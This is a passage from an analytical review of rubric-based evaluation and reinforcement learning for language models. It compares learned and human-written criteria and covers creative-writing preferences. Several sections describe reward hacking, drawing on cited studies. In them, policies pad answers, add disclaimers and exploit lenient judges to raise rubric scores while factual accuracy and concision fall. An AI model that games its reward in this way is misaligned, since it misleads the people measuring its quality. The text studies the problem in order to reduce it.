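The learned criteria and the human ones have almost the same accuracy, but they are mostly wrong on different pairs. Both are right on 798 of the 1,147 pairs, only the learned ones on 152, only the human ones on 155, and neither on 42.

In the email example, the human criteria favored the longer reply because it was more complete. When a user wanted a personal statement polished, the learned criteria wrongly favored a list of suggestions because it had a clear structure, while the human rubric required a revised text. None of the learned criteria covered whether a response had done the task at all.

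The learned criteria are right on 152 of the 194 pairs that the human criteria get wrong, or 78%, close to their overall accuracy. If those pairs depended on qualities that no one can put into words, the learned criteria should fail on them too, so most of the human criteria's errors look like omissions, misplaced emphasis or misjudgements. This inference depends on the learned criteria being more accurate because of their wording, and with two options per pair, some of the 152 will be luck. The result also doesn't mean that a single rubric could get 96% of the pairs right, because a judge wouldn't know which set of criteria to trust when the two disagree.

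Sun and colleagues examined the 42 pairs that both sets got wrong. They attribute 19 to the judge and 5 to probable labeling errors. In the other 18, they think people chose by taste, with no criterion that anyone could check. Those 18 pairs are 1.6% of the benchmark, but that figure can't be a general estimate of how much taste matters, because the benchmark's makers had removed criteria they found subjective.

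On broader benchmarks, the learned criteria barely improve on the judge alone (87.2% against 87.0%), and Skywork leads with 90.3%. Separating the two safety categories in Sun's results from the ten other measures shows where the difference comes from.

| | Two safety categories | Ten other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without criteria | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| Judge with its own criteria | 86.3 | 77.0 |
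| Judge with learned criteria | 77.6 | 89.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 96.2 | 89.2 |

Outside safety, the learned criteria do as well on average as a leading reward model, but they are 17.8 points ahead on precise instructions and 10.9 behind on whether a response stays on topic. They do worse on safety because HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which people preferred a refusal, so only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety. On the overall average, the criteria trail the reward model by three points, and nearly all of that gap comes from missing criteria about when to refuse, which are easy to write.

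### Estimating the share in ordinary chat

Many of the pairs in these benchmarks have a response that is clearly wrong or unsafe. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied more subjective choices. The researchers used seven preference datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

One method for extracting criteria from preference pairs turns each response into a vector and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". A simple statistical model then predicts people's choices from the features.

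Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Chance is 0.5. The features reached an average of 0.672, and a reward model fitted to the same data reached 0.766. By the team's calculation, the features recover 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. (The two averages give 65%, so the published figure is presumably an average of the results for each collection.)

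The *articulated share*, meaning the part of the recoverable preference signal that stated criteria capture, is probably well below 67%. The 67% comes from a prediction that uses the features' numerical values, not their descriptions, and the descriptions match those values only loosely. When the team had a language model read each description and decide which response fitted it better, the correlation between its verdicts and the feature's values averaged only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. For about 12 of the 32 features, there was no reliable match.

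Better criteria might recover more, however. The features keep 84% of the predictive power of the vectors they come from, which puts the vectors' AUC at about 0.70. Most of the shortfall against the reward model was therefore already present in the vectors, which left out something the reward model could use. A judge reading the full responses might find it. The missing test is to have a judge apply the 32 descriptions to new pairs, then predict choices from its verdicts. Movva and colleagues did have a judge apply a dozen such descriptions to 10,000 pairs per collection, but used the results to compare the collections.

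One collection also included annotators' explanations of their own choices, which the method never saw. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features active for that pair. When four features were picked at random from the inactive ones, 33.3% of explanations still matched at least one, so an explanation can easily match a feature that has nothing to do with the pair. The difference between the two rates is still good evidence that the features reflect what people thought they were choosing.

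A feature can predict choices well without being the reason for them. In the same collection, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. When the team read the responses, they found that the remarks about sustainability were irrelevant to the requests, so the annotators were presumably judging relevance. A rubric that penalized sustainability would predict these choices but fail on requests where sustainability is relevant, such as questions about recycling.

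Some of the unexplained signal comes from differences between people. Overall, annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Both preferences are easy to state, but a single list of criteria for everyone cannot match both, and neither can a reward model that gives each response one score. Letting the weight of this feature vary by person raised the AUC by about one percentage point.

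Preferences also vary between datasets. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chances of winning by 31 points, often when the other response was unsafe. A criterion extracted from one group's choices may therefore mislead a judge about another group's preferences.

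### Research reports

General criteria can also fail within a single task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses 5,651 pairs of long reports written by AI systems that search the web. At least three experts with a master's degree or higher compared each pair, and the majority decided the label. The team had already discarded weaker reports, so both in a pair were usually good.

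On held-out pairs, general rubrics written by people ranked the preferred report higher 48.8% of the time, no better than chance, as one would expect if both reports are thorough, well organized and clear. GPT-5 picked the preferred report 59.9% of the time without a rubric and 60.8% with rubrics it wrote for each question. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 65.7% after training to write rubrics that rank the preferred report higher. It saw only the question when it wrote them, so it was predicting choices it had not seen.

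The rubric-writing model's reward combined agreement with the experts' choices and another model's assessment of the rubric. Accuracy was 61.5% with only the assessment as the reward and 64.8% with only the experts' choices. This suggests that writing criteria that separate two good reports is a different skill from writing criteria that look sensible, and that the model learned the first mostly from the experts' choices. Training report-writing systems with the learned rubrics also produced a higher benchmark score than training them with GPT-5's rubrics (49.3 against 43.4).

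It's hard to say how far 65.7% is from the best possible result. Two experts agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper limit. That is right only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose more or less at random on the rest. If they instead leaned toward one report equally strongly on every pair, about 83% of experts would favor it, and a method that always found the favorite would match the majority label about 92% of the time. The learned rubrics' lead over chance is therefore between 37% and 73% of the largest lead possible. The researchers didn't fit a reward model to the same choices, so there is no direct measure of how much a model could learn from them without written criteria.

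## What a rubric leaves out once a model is trained on it

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from fixed sets of responses. Training is a harder test of a rubric, because the policy keeps changing its responses in whatever way raises the score and eventually writes responses that the rubric's writers never saw.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Among ordinary answers this criterion probably works well, since a writer who knows about limewater tends to know the rest. But an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility earns the same nine points as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, so training on this rubric doesn't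 favor the useful remark. If the rubric had twenty criteria, training would favor including both, since longer answers tend to meet more criteria, as on HealthBench. Losing a quality that the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the score, so the policy will lose it whenever that earns a few points elsewhere.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the policy raises its measured score while moving away from the quality that the score stands for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which scoring errors do the most harm. They start from a standard result about the policy that training aims for when the procedure penalizes it for straying from the original model:

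P_trained(y) ∝ P_original(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that true quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the original model's responses, and that the scorer also ranks them from 0 to 1, perhaps in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the response that the scorer places at rank u, then

average quality after training = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

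The exponential gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth. A perfect scorer gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the scorer's order for the worse half of the responses barely lowers that average, but reversing it for the better half lowers the average to 0.60.

A rubric can therefore do well on ordinary pairs and still be a poor guide for training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompt alone and checked how often they favored the response GPT-4.1 preferred. The rubrics did so for 66.2% of pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model the team was about to train, but for only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, and the rubrics probably gave two good responses the same score in many cases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they favored the worse response.

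### Judges that give credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses again with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

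The panel and the training judge use the same criteria and weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
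| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise in mistaken credits with GPT-4o-mini may be mechanical. As the policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if it has found no new way to fool the judge. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 while its training score kept climbing. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9 and stayed close to that level. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in mistaken credits under GPT-4o-mini.

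The team had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases where a judge gave credit by mistake. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. With the bicarbonate rubric from the earlier medical experiments, for instance, a judge might credit "explains the reason for a partial dose" to an answer that recommends a partial dose without explaining it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. If the panel is right about these cases, the wording was clear enough for a capable judge, and the errors are not evidence of a limit on what criteria can express.

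In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure by building known biases into a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline than Mahmoud's team found. Yang's team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to a separate set of research questions. The score from Claude peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and fell to about 46 by step 600, when GPT-4o-mini was giving the Qwen3 model about 95% of the available points on its training rubrics.

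Yang and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with preference-trained reward models in 2023, so the problem isn't unique to rubrics. To reduce it, they leave out a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on one easily fooled criterion. With this change, the final score was about 53 instead of 46. However, this method can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Both judges in the experiment also graded by rubric, so neither score would show the loss of a quality that the rubrics omitted.

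### What the rubrics didn't mention

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing the responses of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a majority verdict on 432 prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on 8.

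The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the kind of criteria in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria, about 26 for each prompt, and found that those that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that rewarded being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. With training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the criteria for correctness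 and omission.

The policy seems to have learned general habits more easily than specific content. It supplied 60.4% of the safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but only 33.7% of the specific medical assertions, up from 21.1%, even though those assertions carry half of the total weight. A policy can learn to advise every patient to see a doctor, but the right fact differs from one question to the next. With the criteria in the prompt, even the untrained model earned about 75% of the available points from the panel, compared with 25% when it saw only the question. Without the criteria in its prompt, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above 38%.

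The omissions may result from the advice developers give to rubric writers. Rezaei and colleagues' prompt for writing rubrics gives "Response is too verbose" as an example of a bad criterion and suggests a limit of 500 words instead. Under the prompt in *Chasing the Tail*, requiring a response to be accurate is too vague, and criteria that a judge would need an outside search to check are not allowed. These rules make verdicts more consistent, but they also exclude the plainest ways to ask for concision and accuracy, two qualities that Mahmoud's policy lost. RubricHub is a separate collection whose writers may have worked from different instructions, but similar rules would help explain why so few of its criteria concern errors or padding.

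Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it is much harder to list everything an answer should avoid than everything it should include. That is true of specific faults, since nobody could foresee every false claim a model might make about a disease. But general criteria such as "contains no false medical claims" and "has no padding" cover such faults without listing them. The judges without rubrics applied standards like these and found the faults. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rubrics were incomplete, but hardly any evidence of a preference that nobody can state.

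Adding the missing criteria might not solve the problem. A judge has to know medicine to apply a criterion about false claims, and training would push the policy toward falsehoods that the judge doesn't recognize. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted negative criteria as a next step but haven't tried it.

The losses may also be less varied than the table suggests. Much of the fall in factual correctness may be an effect of length, as the falls in conciseness and relevance probably are. The factual correctness scale gives 7 to a response with no detectable errors, 5 to one with one or two minor errors and 1 to one with five or more false claims. Because the scale counts errors, a longer answer can get a lower mark even if the same proportion of its claims is true. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that meeting more of the inclusion criteria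 went with more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not with a larger share of false claims (−0.01).

Using a stronger judge in training reduced the damage but didn't remove it. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.95 points lower with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Some of the damage in the GPT-4o-mini runs presumably came from the judge giving credit for criteria that responses hadn't met, but better judging can't add penalties that the rubric leaves out. Even in the best case, science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

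### How well the rubric-free judges stand in for people

The claim that training made the responses worse depends on three language models acting as judges, because no person chose between the two models' responses. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against medical and science experts, but only on whether a response met a given criterion. The judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on passes and failures, which is about as close as human graders come to each other on similar tasks. A judge could do this well and still weigh length against completeness differently from most people.

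Even the judges without rubrics had written instructions that name the five qualities in the table and describe what earns each mark. The judges are also told to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. These instructions are a general rubric, and they penalize exactly what the trained policy had learned to do. The experiment therefore compares two written standards, one with about 26 criteria for each prompt and the other with a single page of instructions for all prompts.

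This makes the result weaker evidence of what people prefer, but more useful evidence of what words can capture. If the instructions led the judges to mark the trained model down, a few general sentences captured something that 26 specific criteria had missed. A third condition that asked the judges only which response is better would show how much the instructions contributed.

People might have rated the longer answers more favorably. When GPT-4o listed likely reasons for users' votes on Chatbot Arena, it cited thoroughness far more often than conciseness. But a patient may not notice that a long answer contains two more false claims than a short one, so a quick vote wouldn't establish which answer is better. Physicians reading both answers without a rubric would be the right judges, and their choices would also show whether the five named qualities are enough.

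The effect was much milder when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations. The judges without rubrics preferred the original model in 407 of the 718 cases where both methods produced a majority, or 57%, and the overall rating they gave fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. Those criteria might explain why the rubric-based verdicts favored the trained model less often, but they can't explain why the ratings from judges without rubrics fell less, because those judges never saw the criteria and the trained model was the same. A likelier reason is that training lengthened the model's answers less on these conversations, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400. Each training configuration ran only once, so another run might give a somewhat different result.

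### Criteria from the policy's own answers

If rubric writers can't foresee how a policy will misbehave, they can add criteria once it does, as Rezaei and colleagues do with OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses, and a control model, which is either the original model or the policy before its latest update, writes several more. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the existing rubric and eight pairs of responses, each with one from the policy and one from the control. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training starts.

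The instructions tell o3-mini to look for signs that a response is gaming the rubric and to base every new criterion on something in one of the two responses. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. These are added to the rubric before the judge scores the responses and the policy is updated.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, of which the rubric lists only some. If g is the direction in which an update moves the policy, then

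‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ S × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_m|)

where the w's are the weights of the unlisted criteria and S measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each important criterion that moves onto the list lowers the limit on how far an update can go in the wrong direction. The argument assumes from the start that true quality consists entirely of criteria, so it can't help to decide whether some of it is impossible to write down.

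The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts, and separately on expert rubrics for science and mathematics questions. The last column of the table comes from the expert set, and the other columns come from the everyday set.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
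| Overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubric | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from pairs, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

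The gain of up to 8 points that Rezaei and colleagues report over fixed human-written rubrics was on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length reduces it to between 2.4 and 3.5 points, so most of the gain seems to come from longer answers. Adding the universal requirement from the checklist experiments to the human rubrics achieved almost as much (a score of 30.3). Both length-controlled scores are still slightly above the unmodified model's. Xu and colleagues' comparison showed a decline only because it used another team's higher figure for that model.

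One published example suggests why the answers grew. A chemist asks for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, and the human rubric already has 20 criteria. One new criterion requires a concise answer with only the necessary steps. Others require reaction times and yields, monitoring at every stage, a purification strategy, an alternative route, an analysis of costs and advice on scaling up. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but most reward the policy for writing more.

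Still, some of the new criteria are the kind that Mahmoud's rubrics lacked. About 8% of the changes guard against gaming, including a criterion that the response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Another new criterion in the glyoxal example requires that the response not switch languages partway through. A person writing a rubric for a chemistry question would be unlikely to think of this criterion, but it is easy to write after watching a model switch languages.

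It is less clear that comparing responses side by side explains the improvement. Criteria from pairs worked better than criteria from single responses on every measure in the table, and Rezaei and colleagues conclude that differences between two responses reveal more than one response can. But in the single-response condition, o3-mini saw only answers from the original model, so it could not spot habits that the policy had picked up in training. Giving o3-mini single responses from the current policy would separate the effect of comparing responses from the effect of seeing the policy's current behavior.

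### Criteria from answers that are already good

Zhang and colleagues look for missing criteria by comparing answers that are better than the policy can currently write. Their method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt and a pool of responses from other models. It scores the pool with this rubric, takes the two highest-scoring responses and asks GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it separates them. Repeating these steps adds criteria that mainly distinguish the highest-ranked responses, where errors have the most weight in the formula at the start of this section.

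In a medical example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc after repeated pain near the inner corner of her eye. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eye, call it an emergency and recommend antibiotics. Both score 18 out of 20, but only one says she needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 then adds a criterion about the scan and makes a few smaller changes to the rubric, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. The first rubric didn't mention a scan, although its importance is easy to put into words.

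Pairs of weaker responses, from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, more often led GPT-4.1 to add penalties or correct obvious mistakes, while pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro more often led it to split broad criteria or require better evidence. A rubric built only from excellent answers may therefore do little to penalize faults those answers don't have, and a policy can develop such faults during training. OnlineRubrics can catch them because it uses the policy's own answers, but it can't draw criteria from answers better than those the policy or its control writes.

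For medicine, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies from the same starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using reward models trained on preferences. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, wrote the rubrics and chose the winners in the final comparison with Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| Reward model, pairs from the untrained policy | 26.8 | 30.4 |
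| Reward model, those pairs plus pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Because GPT-4.1 fills all three roles, the experiment can't test human preference, but it can test how well GPT-4.1 puts its own preferences into words. When GPT-4.1 wrote criteria from the prompt alone, the policy trained on them won less often than one trained on a model of GPT-4.1's choices. When it wrote criteria after comparing a few strong answers to each question, they produced the better policy. Apparently GPT-4.1 could state the standards missing from the first rubrics once it had seen answers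 that differed on them. The policy could also be trained longer on the revised rubrics before its win rate began to fall.

However, the reward models were at a disadvantage. They had 8 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, while the best rubrics drew on answers from 16 leading models to every training question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have worked well with responses from other models when trained on far more data, up to 20 million examples.

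Both remedies go back to comparing answers side by side, but they leave out which answer people preferred. Without that information, o3-mini or GPT-4.1 has to find the differences and choose which ones deserve credit. The comparison can therefore bring out a standard the model already has, such as the need for a scan, but can't teach it a new one. The methods that extract criteria from people's recorded choices can, at least in principle, supply standards the model lacks.

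Even the revised rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choices on at most 49.2% of the pairs from Qwen3-8B, up from 40.3%. Ties count as errors, so it isn't clear how often the rubrics favored the wrong response rather than scoring both the same. Some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4.1-mini, which applied the criteria. Zhang and colleagues also hand-picked the prompts in one of their two general sets so that each had an objectively better answer. They excluded creative writing, giving the example of a request for a good bedtime story, because several quite different stories could all be good.

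## Creative writing and style: what written criteria fail to capture

Written criteria predict readers' votes on short stories much less well than a model trained on the votes does. Spangher and colleagues studied votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others write stories based on it. They compared a *full model*, which learns directly from the stories and votes, with a *criteria model*, which is given only each story's scores on many written criteria. The criteria model achieves 57% of the full model's improvement over chance. To find out what it misses, the team examined the stories where the two models' predictions differed most.

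### What people saw in the texts that criteria underrated

Two annotators read 50 texts per task that the full model had rated high and the criteria model had rated low. The tasks covered stories, news articles, press releases and other kinds of writing. Compared with texts on which the models roughly agreed, about a third stood out for clear writing, just over a quarter for a twist and about one in six for novelty. A twist could be a surprise ending or a move from the immediate subject to something larger. Novelty could be in the idea, the approach or the style.

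One underrated text is a joke about the inventor of the umbrella, who was going to call it a "brella" but hesitated. The full model put the probability that readers had liked the joke at 0.88, and the criteria model put it at 0.28. Readers have to supply the "um" themselves, so the joke could easily score low on a criterion that rewards a punchline.

Qualities such as clarity, twists and novelty are easy to name but hard to turn into criteria, as an appendix to the study shows. The language models GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus looked for differences between the texts that the criteria model got most wrong and similar texts that both it and the full model predicted well. Across 16 tasks, the team collected 129 descriptions of these differences, turned 89 into measurements and checked a sample of each measurement's results. Only 47 of the 89 reliably identified what they described.

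Among the story criteria, the closest to a twist was "withholds a key fact about its situation or narrator". The judge marked 49% of stories as meeting it, but missed some that did withhold a fact. The closest to a novel approach was starting from the prompt and then going elsewhere. The judge marked 73% of stories as meeting that one, though most of them simply carried out the prompt. The check may have been too harsh on the twist criterion, because the people or models doing it saw only the first 1,500 characters of each text, and a twist usually comes at the end.

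Part of clarity was easier to specify. On a mathematics forum, about 20% of the preferred answers that the criteria model underrated give their verdict in the first sentence, compared with 6 to 7% of all answers. A criterion could reward this directly. In a story, however, revealing the outcome in the first sentence would usually spoil the twist. What counts as clear depends on what the reader needs to know at that point, and a judge given only the word *clear* has to work that out.

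The signal that the criteria missed also seems to be a mixture. Among the texts that the criteria model got most wrong, 52% had a quality that could be written as a criterion, 49% had one that looked like a matter of taste, and 54% had a property related to how or where the text appeared. These groups overlap, and 10% of the texts had none of the named properties. Much of what the criteria missed could therefore have been written as a criterion or was unrelated to the writing itself.

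These findings are provisional. The main text presents the two annotators' results as finished, but the appendix describes their reading as incomplete. The annotators also knew that the criteria had missed the texts they were reading, which may have led them to look for subtle qualities. And they were explaining why two models disagreed, not asking the forum's readers why they had voted that way.

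### Two stories about a necromancer

In another experiment, Spangher and colleagues had the full model and the criteria model rank the same stories. For each premise, three small language models wrote 18 stories under six instructions, such as to write like a human or to aim for polished, literary prose. The team added human-written stories for the same premise. One premise, which casts the reader as a necromancer, has 22 stories.

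The story the criteria model ranked highest is a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue. It got full marks on every criterion about escalation and payoff, and zero on both criteria about voice. The story the full model ranked highest is a first-person account with no dialogue, which begins "I was never one for grand gestures". It got zero on the escalation and payoff criteria and full marks on both voice criteria. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth. Across all 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model also ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

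The list included two criteria for voice, and the judge found that both applied to a story that Spangher and colleagues also describe as having a voice. It also covered rhythm. One of the three criteria that best predicted story votes was that the prose holds its rhythm when read aloud, without stumbles.

I think the judge can tell whether a story has a distinctive voice but not whether the voice is any good. Two narrators can both be intimate and idiosyncratic, and readers may love one and find the other tiresome. If both get full marks for voice, the criterion will predict few votes and the fitted model will give it little weight. Poor weighting is also possible, but it seems less likely because the team fitted the weights to readers' votes, and more flexible ways of combining the criteria didn't help.

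The results for dialogue show a similar problem. The table gives the share of stories that are at least a quarter dialogue.

| | Stories the criteria model got wrong | Similar stories both models got right |
|---|---|---|
| Popular stories | 16% | 30% |
| Unpopular stories | 56% | 28% |

The criteria model underrates good stories with little dialogue and overrates bad ones with a lot of it. Dialogue-heavy stories are slightly more popular overall, so the model seems to have learned a rule that is right on average but fails on the exceptions. Adding a criterion about the amount of dialogue wouldn't identify those exceptions. The team also tried a criterion for dialogue that doesn't change the situation, which many writing teachers would call a fault. The judge applied it reliably, but such dialogue was only slightly more common in the overrated stories (13%) than in similar stories that both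 models had got right (10%).

This may explain why describing the missed stories didn't help predict votes. When Spangher and colleagues added nine such descriptions to the story criteria, the difference in AUC between the full model and the criteria model went from 0.121 to 0.122. The descriptions identified where the criteria model tends to go wrong, but not which stories readers like.

Nobody asked people to choose between the two necromancer stories, so the one the full model scored higher isn't necessarily better. Human-written stories provide some evidence for the full model. When it and the criteria model picked different stories for the same premise, readers preferred the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. But some of what the full model had learned wasn't taste, since correcting for about 70 spurious features lowered its AUC on story votes from 0.79 to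 about 0.74.

### Teaching a style with written criteria

Although criteria for voice didn't predict readers' votes well, written criteria can change how a model writes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on rubrics for open-ended tasks. The full collection has more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together. One is for a style the team calls "Plain Narrative", which is meant to correct the machine-sounding tone of many chatbots.

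After training on only about 5,000 samples, the model Rubicon-preview improved by 5.2 percentage points on benchmarks drawn mainly from the humanities. It also scored 2.4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which has about 22 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues report that its answers are more expressive and less formulaic, and that it kept its general abilities. They also had to include rubrics that guard against reward hacking. Style criteria seem especially vulnerable to reward hacking, since a policy rewarded for sounding human could learn to put a hesitation or a small confession in every answer, which would soon make its writing formulaic again.

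Weng and colleagues found that Rubicon-preview did better than the model it started from on several open-ended benchmarks, especially the second version of Arena-Hard, but worse at following explicit instructions, as measured by IFEval and IFBench. The checklist experiments showed the opposite pattern, with the clearest gains on explicit constraints. Rubrics can evidently push a model toward either kind of quality, depending on what they reward. But a language model judges benchmarks like Arena-Hard, so a higher score doesn't show that human readers prefer the prose.

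Teaching a style may also be easier than defining it, because during training the rubric only has to rank the policy's own answers. A large language model can already write plain prose because its training data contains plenty of it, so the word *plain* only needs to be specific enough for a judge to recognize the plainer answers. A rubric could teach plainness this way without distinguishing a plain story that moves its readers from one that bores them.

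*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of 1,800 pairs of creative texts, and its scoring guide, which has a similar imbalance. On a scale from 0 to 3, a text gets 1 if, for example, it follows a rigid template in which every paragraph starts with a subheading, or uses words like "quantum" outside science. To get 3, it should be original and engaging, and it will often exceed expectations in a surprising way. A program could check for the subheadings, but the description of a top score mostly names the qualities that the annotators have to judge.

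The annotators had a guide, but they also trained for eight hours, which included scoring 50 practice texts and discussing their disagreements as a group. They would have needed less practice if the guide had fully specified originality. The examples and discussion presumably taught them what the guide's words meant, much as a new editor learns a magazine's taste by seeing what it accepts.

### What reward models learn about taste

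The results from WritingPreferenceBench suggest that general-purpose reward models, though fitted to people's choices, mostly fail to capture whatever written criteria miss about what readers like. Twenty language models wrote the benchmark's texts, and the team discarded about 15% of them for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt. Three trained annotators scored the rest. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of the three agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least a point.

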